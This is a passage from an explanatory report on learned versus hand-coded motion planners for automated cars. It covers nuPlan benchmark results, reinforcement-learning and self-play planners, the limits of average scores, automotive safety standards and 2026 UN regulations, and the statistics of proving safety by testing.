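| PDM-Open | Learned | 54 | 50 | 86 |
| IDM | Hand-coded | 77 | 76 | 38 |
| PDM-Closed | Hand-coded | 92 | 93 | 42 |
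| Recorded human path | – | 80 | 94 | 100 |

IDM just follows the middle of the lane and keeps its distance from the car in front, but it drove better than every learned planner. PDM-Closed, which tries 15 variations of IDM and picks the best, scored about 20 points higher than the best network.

PDM-Open, a small network that Dauner and colleagues built as a baseline, had the best open-loop score in the table, meaning that it forecast human driving most accurately. Its only inputs were the centreline of the route and the car's own motion, so it could avoid other vehicles only by luck. In closed loop, its small errors built up until the car left the road, as expected from Ross and Bagnell's argument.

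A simpler version of PDM-Open seemed to have the copycat problem. With only the car's current motion as input, it scored 69 in open loop and 51 in reactive closed loop. Adding the previous two seconds of motion raised the open-loop score to 72 but cut the closed-loop score to 38. PlanCNN, which drove best among the networks, received no information about the car's own motion. Dauner and colleagues suggest that this may be why it did well.

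The 2023 nuPlan challenge averaged all three scores, so their entry combined PDM-Closed with a network that corrected only the part of the path beyond two seconds. nuPlan's controller uses just the first two seconds, so the network improved the forecast without changing how the car drove. The entry came first out of 25 teams. In a later version of the planner, they let the network correct the whole path, and the reactive closed-loop score fell from 92 to 58. The other top entries also added hand-written processing to learned forecasts, much as SafetyNet had done with a learned planner on real roads.

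The hand-coded planners' lead may be partly due to how nuPlan tested them. PDM-Closed picks its path with a scoring function that closely resembles the one nuPlan uses to grade it. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), a paper on the benchmark, adds that IDM may have an unfair advantage when the surrounding traffic also runs on IDM. That can't fully explain IDM's lead, since it also beat the networks when the traffic replayed human driving, although it beat PlanCNN by only three points. PDM-Closed also never changes lanes, which barely lowered its score.

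Even so, the results undercut the common claim that hand-written rules generalise badly. Researchers had often used that claim to justify learned planners, and many had compared their networks only with other networks.

### Practice instead of copying

Reinforcement learning addresses compounding error directly, because the network practises in the situations that its own mistakes produce. Waymo's researchers used it in *Imitation Is Not Enough*. Their method, BC-SAC, combined imitation with reinforcement learning on recorded scenes to make the planner more robust in dangerous situations, according to *DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese carmaker Xiaomi. *CarPlanner* (2025) then described a planner trained by reinforcement learning that beat both imitation and hand-coded planners on nuPlan. Its developers believed it was the first such planner to do so.

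GigaFlow, which Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues presented in 2025, used no human driving. It relies on self-play, in which copies of one network control many of the vehicles in a simulated town and all learn at once. The surrounding traffic therefore drives better as the network improves. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen describe a similar system they built at the University of Tartu. Each vehicle earned 0.25 points for every waypoint it reached and lost points for colliding, leaving the road or running a red light. The size of each penalty varied at random from vehicle to vehicle. A vehicle with a tiny collision penalty drove recklessly, and the others had to learn to cope with it.

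GigaFlow's developers reported that it drove more than three million simulated kilometres between incidents, in a test where the other traffic consisted of copies of itself. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) reports that GigaFlow also scored 93.8 on the reactive version of Val14, against 92.1 for PDM-Closed. So by 2025 a network trained without imitating human drivers was slightly ahead of the hand-coded planner that had beaten all the imitation-trained planners two years earlier.

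The difference was larger on unusual scenes. Wu and colleagues at the simulation company Applied Intuition added roadworks, crashed vehicles and jaywalking pedestrians to real street maps, and trained a planner there by self-play. On InterPlan, a benchmark of 80 scenes with similar hazards, it scored 70.9 and PDM-Closed scored 42. SPDM, an extension of PDM-Closed, scored 63.7 when it considered 60 candidate paths at each step, but only 42 with 15. Urban Driver, an imitation planner, scored 4. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the training scenes resembled the test scenes, so the result is limited to preparing for known kinds of hazard. It still weakens the case for hand-coded planners, because PDM-Closed scored far lower here than the 92 it achieved on ordinary scenes.

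### DriveZero

The *DriveZero* report has the strongest nuPlan results so far. The system has a "teacher" called DriveRL, which receives exact positions from the simulator, and a "student" that drives from camera images. DriveRL began with random settings. It practised in about 920,000 scenes that started from nuPlan recordings, with nearly 200,000 simulations running at once on 96 graphics processors. Training took about 21 hours. The recordings supplied the starting positions, the goals and some of the traffic, but DriveRL never learned to match the human's path. Its reward at each step *t* was

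$$r_t = h_t + (1-d_t)\Big(g_t + \frac{1}{110}\prod_{k=1}^{6} q_{t,k}\Big)$$

Here *h* is a penalty of 1 for a collision and usually more for leaving the road, *d* is 1 if such an event ends the run and 0 otherwise, and *g* is a bonus of 0.5 for reaching the goal. The six *q* values run from 0 to 1 and cover crossing lanes, keeping to the centreline, distance from the kerb, comfort, time to collision and speeding. Because the formula multiplies them, a smooth ride can't make up for tailgating. If five values are 1 and the sixth is 0.2, the product is 0.2, whereas the average would be 0.87.

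The table shows scores on Val14 and on Test14-hard, a set of 272 harder scenes. It includes Flow Planner, one of the stronger recent imitation planners, for comparison.

| Planner | Val14, non-reactive | Val14, reactive | Hard scenes, non-reactive | Hard scenes, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human path | 93.5 | 80.3 | 86.0 | 68.8 |
| PDM-Closed (hand-coded) | 92.8 | 92.1 | 65.1 | 75.2 |
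| Flow Planner (imitation) | 90.4 | 83.3 | 76.5 | 70.4 |
| DriveRL (reinforcement learning) | 95.2 | 94.3 | 90.0 | 89.2 |

DriveRL beat the replayed human driving in every column. The reactive columns overstate its lead, since a recording can't respond when the simulated traffic behaves differently from the traffic the human faced. In the fairer non-reactive comparison, its lead on Val14 is 1.6 points. Part of that lead may come from nuPlan's controller, which Dauner and colleagues noted sometimes drifts away from the recorded path. These scores don't show that DriveRL drives more safely than a person. The evidence that it outperforms PDM-Closed is much stronger, with a lead of 14 to 25 points on the hard scenes.

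DriveRL improved a little more with a routine that hand-coded planners have used since Boss. Before acting, it can simulate up to 64 candidate actions a few steps ahead, score them, and switch if one is clearly better than its first choice. This raised its average score over six nuPlan tests from 93.0 to 93.6.

The student plans its path from the images of four cameras. For each recorded scene, it learned to reproduce the teacher's path instead of the human's. This change alone made it slightly worse. It scored 93.6 on the NAVSIM benchmark, against 93.9 for the same network trained on human paths. Xiaomi's team then raised the score to 94.4 by giving the teacher different destinations from the same starting point. A recording can't supply these extra paths, because the human went only one way. *TerraTransfer++* (2026), published a month later, also uses a self-play teacher to train a camera-based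 planner without human demonstrations.

Driving from cameras in closed loop is still much harder than driving with perfect information. On HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs real streets as images, the best version of the student completed 54.5 per cent of its routes on average. This was the best result in Xiaomi's comparison, and the student had not trained on that simulator. Xiaomi has also run DriveRL on a small fleet of real cars, using the cars' own perception. The report describes a demonstration on a crowded city road but gives no figures for distance, takeovers or collisions.

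### Why a high score is not assurance

Assurance means justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe, backed by evidence that others can examine. An average score is a poor basis for assurance. A planner that scores 94 in each of 100 scenes, because it is a bit slow and jerky, has the same average as one that scores 100 in 94 scenes and zero in the other six, where it crashes.

DriveRL's detailed results show that a planner can score well on average and still cause collisions. Its reactive Val14 score of 94.3 includes a collision score of 98.57. If every at-fault collision reduced its scene's collision score to zero, the missing 1.43 per cent would amount to 16 of the 1,118 scenes. Each scene lasts 15 seconds, so DriveRL would have caused 16 collisions in less than five hours of simulated driving. Val14 over-represents difficult moments and the simulated traffic is crude, so this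 is not a crash rate for real roads, but a company couldn't justify putting a car on the street based on this result.

The nuPlan score also leaves out running red lights, so a planner can score higher while running more of them. Xiaomi's team tested this with a smaller training run. A planner that received the state of the traffic lights, but no penalty for ignoring them, ran red lights in 3.88 per cent of cases where the human driver had complied. Adding a penalty to the reward cut the rate to 2.03 per cent but lowered all six nuPlan scores, by between 1.2 and 3.1 points.

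Similarly, the camera-based student "surpassed" the human driver on NAVSIM, by 95.3 to 94.8, only because it made more progress. It scored 99.2 for avoiding collisions and 97.3 for time to collision, while the human had perfect marks for both. Xiaomi's team shows scenes in which the human hesitated although the road ahead was clear, and the student drove on. Driving on is sometimes better, but the human may have had a reason to hesitate that the recording doesn't show.

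Small differences at the top of these tables mean little. DriveRL and the planner by Wu and colleagues are 0.06 points apart on reactive Val14, but the score reported on that test for CaRL, another planner trained by reinforcement learning, differs by 2.5 points between tables. It is 93.1 in Xiaomi's table and 90.6 in the one by Wu and colleagues.

A planner trained by self-play may also drive in ways that people don't expect, because it has practised mostly with copies of itself. *SPACeR* (2025) lists this among the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads. A little imitation of human driving seems to help when training maps are scarce. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), planners trained by self-play on 100 maps caused collisions in 28.9 per cent of tests, and adding 30 minutes of human driving data cut this to 16.8 per cent. Training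 on 50,000 maps with no human data reduced the rate much further, to 3.8 per cent.

The Tartu team's attempt to reproduce GigaFlow shows how a reward can go wrong. Their planners scored about 30 on the standard test routes of CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, where GigaFlow had scored 93. Some of the gap comes from scale, since their networks were a tenth of the size and they trained each on a single graphics processor. They also trained on a map of Tartu instead of CARLA's towns. Sisask and colleagues watched recordings of 110 red-light violations. Most came from a mismatch between CARLA's definition of a violation and their own, but about 16 per cent came from a flaw in the reward. The simulator represented a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction, with a penalty for crossing it, so the car pulled into the oncoming lane and drove round the end of the line.

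The team also had to infer how the planner treated stop signs by watching it drive, whereas Boss's engineers could read their rule for a four-way stop in the code. The team had deliberately set no penalty for passing stop signs, because most of those on the Tartu map mean "give way". After watching 117 violations, they concluded that the planner stopped only when another vehicle was approaching. Even then it was unreliable, and in 14 per cent of the violations the car failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

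## What did safety standards ask for that a learned planner could not supply?

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for software safety, in 2011 and revised it in 2018. Under the standard, engineers first write down what the software must do, then show which part of the software does it and which tests confirm it. With a learned planner, they can still write the requirement and run the tests, but they can't show which part of the planner meets the requirement. The Tartu team, for example, had to watch their planner drive to learn how it treated stop signs.

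### From a hazard to a line of code

ISO 26262 deals with functional safety, which means preventing harm from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Engineers first list hazards, such as following another vehicle too closely, and then rate each one on three scales. Severity runs from S1 to S3, where S3 includes deaths. Exposure, from E1 to E4, is how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters. Controllability, from C1 to C3, is how hard it would be for the driver or anyone else involved to avoid the harm. A table in the standard turns the ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), and adding the three numbers gives the same result. A total of 10 means ASIL D, the most demanding level, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. At 6 or below, ordinary quality management is enough.

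Suppose the hazard is that the car fails to yield to a pedestrian at a crossing without traffic lights. The pedestrian could die (S3), and a car in a city reaches crossings on almost every trip (E4). If the car is driverless, nobody on board can brake, so controllability is C3. These ratings add up to 10, so the requirement to yield is rated ASIL D. With a person supervising, the rating depends on how many drivers would brake in time. If at least 90 per cent would, controllability is C2 and the rating drops to ASIL C, and if at least 99 per cent would, it drops to ASIL B. The same planner therefore has to meet less strict requirements in driver assistance than in driverless operation, provided engineers can justify assuming that drivers pay attention.

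Under ISO 26262, the safety integrity level determines how much rigour developers must apply. The principle, as Salay and Czarnecki (2018) summarise it in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, is that enough rigour in development makes the remaining risk acceptable. Machine-learning researchers normally judge a network by how often it is wrong, but error rates are not the main focus of the standard.

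Engineers next turn the hazard into a safety goal, such as "the car shall not drive into a person on a crossing". They refine the goal in stages, into functional, technical and finally software requirements, and in doing so they have to settle cases that the goal leaves open. One is what to do when a pedestrian appears late. The distance *d* that a car needs to stop is

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a} + v\,t$$

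where *v* is its speed, *a* its braking rate and *t* the delay before the brakes respond. At 10 metres per second (36 km/h), with firm braking of 4 m/s² and the 0.3-second delay that Junior had, the car needs 12.5 + 3 = 15.5 metres. With emergency braking of 8 m/s² it needs 9.25 metres. The software requirement might then have three parts. If the stop line is at least 15.5 metres away, brake normally. If it is between 9.25 and 15.5 metres away, brake harder. If it is nearer than that, the car can't stop in time, so brake at the limit and sound the horn.

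A programmer can write this as three branches and label each with the number of its requirement. A reviewer can then spot a fault, such as 14.5 in the code where the requirement has 15.5, by reading the code. Testers run at least one scene through every branch and try distances just below and just above each boundary. All of this goes into the safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for its stated use. In ISO 26262, the safety case lists the hazards, the goals, the refined requirements and the test results. Salay and Czarnecki describe the result as a "clear traceability path from the implemented software to the hazards".

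### Where the trace breaks

A developer with a learned planner can go through the same steps for the crossing and get this far:

| Step | Hand-coded planner | Learned planner |
|---|---|---|
| Safety goal | Don't drive into a person on a crossing | The same |
| Software requirement | Three braking rules, by distance | The same |
| Design | A crossing module that applies the rules | No part with this job |
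| Code | Three labelled branches | The same arithmetic for every scene |
| Tests | Scenes for each branch and each boundary | Scenes with crossings, chosen without knowing the boundaries |

A neural network's code is short and generic. It multiplies the inputs by the trained numbers, adds up the results and passes them to the next layer. The trained numbers make the car yield, and the same numbers help it follow lanes and join queues. A reviewer can't check them against the figure of 15.5 metres, because no single number represents it.

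Some of the standard's measures still produce a result for a network, but the result loses its meaning. One is code coverage, the share of the program that the tests have run. For the hand-coded rules, coverage of two-thirds means that one of the three braking distances has not been tested. A network runs nearly all of its code on every scene, so a single drive down an empty road can give full coverage without testing how the network responds to a pedestrian.

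Changes to a learned planner are also harder to review. If an engineer corrects a hand-written crossing module, reviewers can see which lines changed and which requirements those lines serve. Retraining a network to fix its behaviour at crossings can alter all of its weights, which can unintentionally change its behaviour at junctions.

The contrast is less sharp for real planners than in this example. Many hand-coded planners have no explicit rule for yielding. They yield because they score a path through the pedestrian as worse than the alternatives, and the weights behind that score affect other manoeuvres too, as with the left turn and the van. An engineer can read such a program and still be unable to trace a requirement cleanly to the car's behaviour. Most of these cars also used a neural network for perception, so hand-coding the planner preserved only part of the trace from the camera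 to the brakes.

### What the standard's methods assume

In *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki of the University of Waterloo in Canada judged that about 40 per cent of the techniques the standard lists for individual software units don't apply to machine learning. They also advised against single-network systems, which they called end-to-end learning, because the standard is written for systems with separate parts to which engineers can assign requirements.

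The follow-up by Salay and Czarnecki covers every requirement in the software part of the standard, including its 83 recommended methods. Some of the methods can't be applied to a network for trivial reasons. The guidelines on naming conventions and strong typing, for example, are meant for people who write code, and nobody writes the numbers in a network. Salay and Czarnecki were more concerned with two obstacles that affect many methods. A network may have no specification to check it against, and engineers may be unable to interpret what it has learned.

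They put a figure on each obstacle. For a given ASIL *a*, the score is

$$S(a) = \frac{\sum_m C(m)\,R(m,a)}{\sum_m R(m,a)}$$

The sum runs over all the methods *m* of one type. *R* is 1 if the standard recommends the method at that level and 2 if it highly recommends it. *C* is 1 if engineers can still use the method despite the obstacle and 0 if they can't. If the standard highly recommended code inspection and static analysis, recommended formal proof, and only inspection became impossible, the score would be 3 out of 5, or 0.6. Averaged over the four levels, the scores were:

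| Situation | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but an interpretable program | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but an uninterpretable program | 26% | 97% |

Verification here means checking the design and code against the requirements, for instance by inspection, while testing means running the software. The scores rest on Salay and Czarnecki's own judgement of which methods can still be used, and a usable method isn't necessarily effective. Because the scores only count usable methods, losing three-quarters of the verification methods doesn't mean the car is four times as dangerous.

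The second row is more relevant to planners. Salay and Czarnecki drew their examples from perception, where a specification is hard to write. No list of conditions captures every pedestrian. A rule that requires two arms, two legs and a standing posture, for example, misses somebody in a wheelchair. But a planner that receives the pedestrian's position can have a fairly exact specification for yielding, as the braking rules show. If that planner is a network, its developers can still use nearly all of the testing methods, but they lose most of the ways of checking the design without running it. They therefore depend much more on tests, and on how much tests can prove.

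Salay and Czarnecki argue that a large training set doesn't make up for a missing specification. The braking rules apply to every possible scene, including those nobody has thought of. A set of recordings covers only the scenes in it, may contain few dangerous ones, and can become out of date as traffic changes. Successful training doesn't replace verification either, because it shows only that the network fits the examples.

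Their first recommendation was a "decision gate", in which developers ask whether they can specify a safety requirement completely before using machine learning for it. If they can, they should program it instead. Developers can't completely specify "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres", so they may use machine learning for it. They can specify "detect obstacles within 10 metres", because engineers can combine lidar, radar and ordinary signal processing to do it. Sometimes developers can replace a requirement they can't specify with a stricter one they can, since a car that avoids every obstacle also avoids every pedestrian.

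Applied to planning, the gate comes close to a written justification for what the industry was doing. Under it, developers would write code by hand for stopping at a red light, keeping a safe distance and yielding to somebody already on the crossing. But the gate doesn't settle every planning decision. A careful driver also yields to a person who is about to step out, and "about to" is no easier to define than "pedestrian". No one at Motional had a complete specification of how early to join a queue in the turning lane, either.

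For requirements like these, Salay and Czarnecki recommended writing the strongest partial specification possible, together with requirements for the training data. A partial specification constrains the output without fixing it. In their notation, with *F* for the network and *I* for an input,

$$\forall I:\quad I \vDash pre \;\Rightarrow\; (I, F(I)) \vDash post$$

For the crossing, *pre* might be "a pedestrian is on the crossing and the car can still stop", and *post* "the path ends before the stop line". This leaves how gently to brake up to the network. Another kind of constraint is an invariant, a change to the input that must not change the output. For example, moving the pedestrian from the left half of the crossing to the right should not turn a decision to stop into a decision to go.

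Engineers can use such constraints to choose training data, penalise violations during training and test the finished network. They can also use them to check each output while the car drives, an approach that became the basis for pairing a learned planner with a separate checker. The 2018 report therefore argues for hand-coding but also outlines how to manage without it. It still excludes single-network systems, because Salay and Czarnecki assumed that machine learning would supply individual components within a conventionally designed system.

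ISO 26262 doesn't ban machine learning. It grades its methods as recommendations and lets developers use others if they can justify them. But its drafters assumed that people would write the software, and didn't provide for software learned from data. Fourteen years after the first edition, *Bridging Gaps in ISO 26262 for Testing Machine Learning (ML) Systems* (Iyenghar, 2025) was still proposing to add machine-learning phases to the standard's life cycle.

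### Hazards without a fault

A learned planner can also fail without any component malfunctioning, a kind of failure that ISO 26262 doesn't cover. For example, the sensors and computer could work and the network could run exactly as its developers trained it, but the car could still drive over a crossing in front of a pedestrian with a pushchair because the training data contained too few people with pushchairs.

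ISO 21448, "safety of the intended functionality", addresses hazards that come from the limits of sensors and algorithms, and from misuse that developers could have foreseen. ISO issued a preliminary version in 2019 and the full standard in 2022. Developers following it sort driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, then work to shrink both hazardous groups. The unknown hazardous group is the difficult one, because the developers' safety argument has to cover scenarios they haven't identified.

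A hand-coded planner can also be dangerous without containing a bug. If its code predicts that pedestrians will keep their current speed, it will treat someone standing at the kerb as though they will stay there, and it may hit them if they step out. ISO 21448, which covers such hazards, thus weakened one advantage of hand-coding, because tracing code perfectly to a requirement doesn't help if the requirement is wrong. Salay and Czarnecki, who had only a draft of the standard, observed that it addressed hazards at the level of the vehicle and didn't tell developers how to build the software. The standard therefore did little to replace the software methods that machine learning had made unusable.

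Underwriters Laboratories, an American safety-standards organisation, published UL 4600 in 2020 for vehicles that drive without human supervision. The standard requires a safety case, which at its simplest consists of claims, arguments and evidence, but leaves the design and development process to the company. For example, the claim might be that the car yields to pedestrians at crossings in its operating domain. The argument could rest on a readable rule, or on a learned planner together with extensive tests, a restricted set of roads and a separate check on each path. UL 4600 also lists topics the case must cover, including the quality of training data, and calls for an independent assessment.

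This lets a developer of a learned planner make an argument that the methods in ISO 26262 did not allow for. It also makes the result depend on who judges the argument. Two competent assessors would agree that a test for one of three branches is missing, but they may disagree about whether 50,000 simulated crossings are enough.

In December 2024 ISO published its own document on the subject, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800). It covers AI in series-production vehicles, mainly machine learning, and describes properties of AI systems that developers can use to argue convincingly that no unreasonable risk remains. Its table of contents shows how far the emphasis had moved from code, with clauses on applying ISO 26262 to AI, deriving safety requirements "to manage uncertainty", analysing and maintaining data sets, and retraining and re-approving a model after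 release.

Under the document, developers may use machine learning in a safety-related system if they can justify doing so. But it is a "publicly available specification", which is more provisional than a full standard, and ISO has already marked it for revision. It also doesn't cover particular methods in detail, including deep neural networks, which nearly every learned planner uses.

### The UN regulations of 2026

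Governments reached a similar position in June 2026, when the United Nations forum for vehicle rules approved two texts on automated driving. The texts share most of their technical content but differ in legal force. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, including the EU members, Japan and South Korea, and it binds those that apply it. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for a wider group that includes the United States and China. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's commentary, describes it as a "non-binding" template for national rules. Both texts start at SAE Level 3, where the car drives itself in some conditions but a person must take over on request, so they exclude driver assistance.

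Regulation 185 is not yet in force. It can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, because the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gave member countries six months to object. More than a fifth of them would have to object to stop it. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News had expected the regulation to take effect about a month after the vote.

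The draft rules require a manufacturer to show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer must run an audited safety management system, a set of company procedures for finding and controlling risks. It must also submit a safety case supported by simulation, track tests and road tests, record data in the car, and report safety problems after release. Japan's representative said the drafts rely more on these elements than on strict tests with pass marks, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

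Lawyers who have analysed the global regulation on automated driving found nothing in it that rules learned planners in or out. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* reports that the draft sets no numerical performance requirements and mandates no specific technology. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, calls the adopted version "technology-neutral". The requirements concern the system's behaviour, whatever kind of software is driving. For example, the system "shall not cause a collision". The draft did include a statement on the use of artificial intelligence, which the industry associations CLEPA and OICA, in *ADS* (2025), asked to have clarified.

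A learned planner can be treated differently even under a neutrally worded standard, because someone has to assess the safety case. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *AI*, a proposal for a UN working group warned that approval authorities "lack a frame of reference" for auditing how manufacturers develop AI for safety-critical functions. An assessor can trace a requirement to a line of code with methods the industry has used for years. With a learned planner, the manufacturer may first have to persuade the assessor to accept its kind of evidence.

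In October 2026 Japan proposed that the group in charge of the regulations consider requirements specific to single-network systems, which it called end-to-end. According to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, Japan was concerned that engineers have little insight into such a system's decisions, may be unable to reproduce them, and have trouble finding the root cause of an accident. Japan also listed benefits, including more flexible responses to traffic and less need for detailed maps. It proposed identifying and then discussing the issues before considering amendments, so any rule specific to these systems is some way off.

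In *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, recommended that AI driving systems explain how they reach specific decisions from specific inputs. A learned planner would have difficulty doing this. A developer could train a second network to produce a sentence such as "stopping for the pedestrian", but Salay and Czarnecki had ruled out this kind of explanation as safety evidence because it describes how a human might justify the decision, not how the network made it.

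How to approve updates is also unsettled. At a UN meeting in 2022, OICA, which represents carmakers, supported the view that a new version of AI software needs approval if the original did (GlobalAutoRegs, *Views on Artificial Intelligence*, 2022). Re-approval is a greater burden for learned planners, because retraining can change any part of their behaviour. In October 2026 the Netherlands suggested auditing the company's AI development process, including its data, validation and change control. One stated aim was to avoid re-approving every updated model.

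### Did the standards cause the exclusion?

The dates are evidence against the idea that safety standards kept machine learning out of the planner, since Google's project began two years before ISO 26262 came out. The standard applies to series-production vehicles, so it was not an obvious fit for a small fleet of modified test cars with safety drivers. Binding rules came much later. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets out how the EU approves the driving systems of fully automated vehicles, appeared after hand-coded planners had been the norm for more than a decade.

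The use of machine learning in perception is stronger evidence that the standards were not enough to keep it out of safety-critical software. A network that recognises pedestrians has no complete specification and no readable logic, so it faces both of the obstacles that Salay and Czarnecki identified. Developers adopted such networks anyway because hand-written detectors worked so badly, and used them in cars where missing a pedestrian could be fatal.

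In the United States the standards had little direct force. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, none of which covers the planner. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the federal road-safety regulator, explains that a country that supports a global regulation is expected to begin the process of adopting it, but may then report that it cannot. Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy the UN text into its own regulations. One mismatch is that federal law requires US vehicle standards to be specific and objective, which a safety case is not. NHTSA is updating its guidance on automated driving and may add a chapter on safety cases, but that guidance is voluntary, and the comment period runs until July 2027.

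A voluntary standard can still matter in court. After a crash, an injured person can argue that the manufacturer departed from accepted engineering practice, and US courts generally let juries treat an industry standard as evidence of that practice. Whether the manufacturer followed the standard doesn't decide the case by itself. But a company that has to explain in court why its car drove over a crossing would rather show a requirement, a rule and a test report than a set of learned parameters. This gave lawyers and safety managers a reason to prefer readable planners even where no regulator required them.

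Contracts probably had a more regular effect. Carmakers buy much of their software and electronics from suppliers, and their contracts commonly require compliance with ISO 26262. The standard calls for an agreement on which company does which safety work. A supplier that has promised an ASIL D component needs safety evidence its customer's engineers will accept, and in the 2010s that evidence was hard to produce for a neural network. The pressure was much weaker on a company like Waymo, which wrote its own driving software and ran its own fleet. Since Waymo also used a hand-coded planner, contracts can't be the main explanation either. Most of their terms are confidential, so it is hard to tell how often they were the deciding factor.

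Suppliers and carmakers still disagree about how to divide this responsibility. In October 2026 the UK presented initial ideas for approving a driving system separately from the car it goes into, so that a supplier would not have to repeat the whole assessment for each model. The UK warned that companies might withhold information from each other and that legal responsibility could become unclear. Both problems are worse for a learned planner, because the carmaker can't make up for missing information by reading the code.

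The standards therefore reinforced a choice that engineers had already made. They gave developers terms for defending that choice and made it harder to change, especially for suppliers. After 2020, however, the standards became steadily easier to satisfy with a learned planner.

### The comparison with aviation

In aviation, a standard comes closer to keeping machine learning out by itself. DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011, grades software from Level E, where a failure has no effect on safety, to Level A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft. As in ISO 26262, engineers must trace requirements to code and code to tests. At Level A they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If a program acts only when *X* and *Y* are both true, the tests need one case with both true, one with only *X* false and one with only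 *Y* false. The numbers a neural network learns in training contain no such conditions to test.

American and European regulators recognise DO-178C as a way of meeting their rules but do not formally require it. A manufacturer that departs from it must convince them, before the aircraft enters service, that its alternative is as good. An American car company needs no such federal approval for its planner, although California and some other states require permits for driverless testing.

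The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been developing a way to approve machine learning. Its 2024 guidance introduces "learning assurance", which replaces the trace through the code with evidence about the data, the training process and the network's performance on new inputs. Car standards made much the same change between ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800. EASA limited the guidance to systems that assist a human or work alongside one, and left more autonomous systems for later. By 2024, car developers were already running learned planners on public roads.

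## Can testing alone show that a planner is safe?

When developers can't trace a requirement through a network's code, the newer standards let them use evidence of how the network performs. Most of that evidence has to come from driving on roads, on test tracks or in simulation. The amount of driving they need depends mainly on how rare the harm is.

Suppose a car has the same small chance *r* of a death in every mile, whatever happened in earlier miles. Its chance of driving *n* miles without a death is then (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below *r*, testers need a run so long that a car with rate *r* would complete it without a death only 5 per cent of the time:

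$$(1-r)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-r)} \approx \frac{3}{r}$$

The 3 comes from ln 0.05, which is −2.996, and ln(1 − *r*) is almost exactly −*r* when *r* is tiny. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock from the American research institute RAND, used the 2013 US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 2.996 by that rate gives 275 million miles.

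The US rate has hardly changed since then. It was 1.10 in 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026). The estimate for the first half of 2026 is 1.02, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*.

| US death rate | Deaths per 100 million miles | Miles needed without a death |
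|---|---|---|
| 2013 (used by RAND) | 1.09 | 275 million |
| 2025, full year | 1.10 | 272 million |
| 2026, first half | 1.02 | 294 million |

The full-year figure is better to compare with RAND's because the fatality rate can rise during the year. In 2014 it rose from 0.99 in the first quarter to 1.17 in the last, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate*.

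Kalra and Paddock imagined 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph, a larger test fleet than any they knew of. It would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, so they concluded that developers could not prove safety this way before releasing the cars. Waymo had passed 200 million driverless miles by August 2026 and was adding millions a week, so a large company can now cover the distance. But Waymo did so largely by running a public service, so the evidence came after release. The formula also holds only if nobody dies and the car and conditions stay the same. A single death raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, or roughly 430 million miles at the 2025 rate.

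Showing that a car is better than human drivers takes far more driving. If its true death rate were 20 per cent lower than theirs, a test with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference would take 11 billion miles. A 5 per cent improvement would take 215 billion. Less serious harm is much easier to measure. Driving 3.9 million miles without a reported injury is enough to show that a car matches the human rate of reported injuries, and 1.6 million miles without a reported crash is enough for crashes. But a planner that rarely scrapes other cars in slow traffic could still be bad at handling the fast, unusual situations in which people die.

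### The same arithmetic for hand-written code

The formula does not depend on how developers made the software. In 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA made this argument about conventional programs, such as those that control aircraft, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered black-box testing, which means giving a program inputs and checking its outputs without looking inside. If the chance of failure on a ten-hour flight must be one in a billion, the average time between failures must be about ten billion hours. Waiting for one failure would take more than 1.1 million years with one test unit, or 114 years with 10,000 units.

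Butler and Finelli also considered predicting reliability from the progress of debugging. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after the first fix to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to fix 23 bugs to reach the aircraft target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, two British-based researchers on software reliability, reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If assessors know nothing about a system except that it has run for *n* hours without failing, and treat every failure rate as equally plausible beforehand, its chance of surviving another *m* hours is

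$$\frac{n}{n+m}$$

When *m* equals *n*, the chance is one half. By the same reasoning, a car that has driven 275 million miles without a death has only an even chance of driving the next 275 million without one.

Cars have an easier target than aircraft, though. At 25 mph, the death rate with human drivers is about 2.7 per ten million hours, roughly 2,700 times the failure rate in Butler and Finelli's aircraft example and within their category of "moderate reliability". A large fleet can therefore produce useful evidence about road deaths, while their test of aircraft software would take longer than any programme could last.

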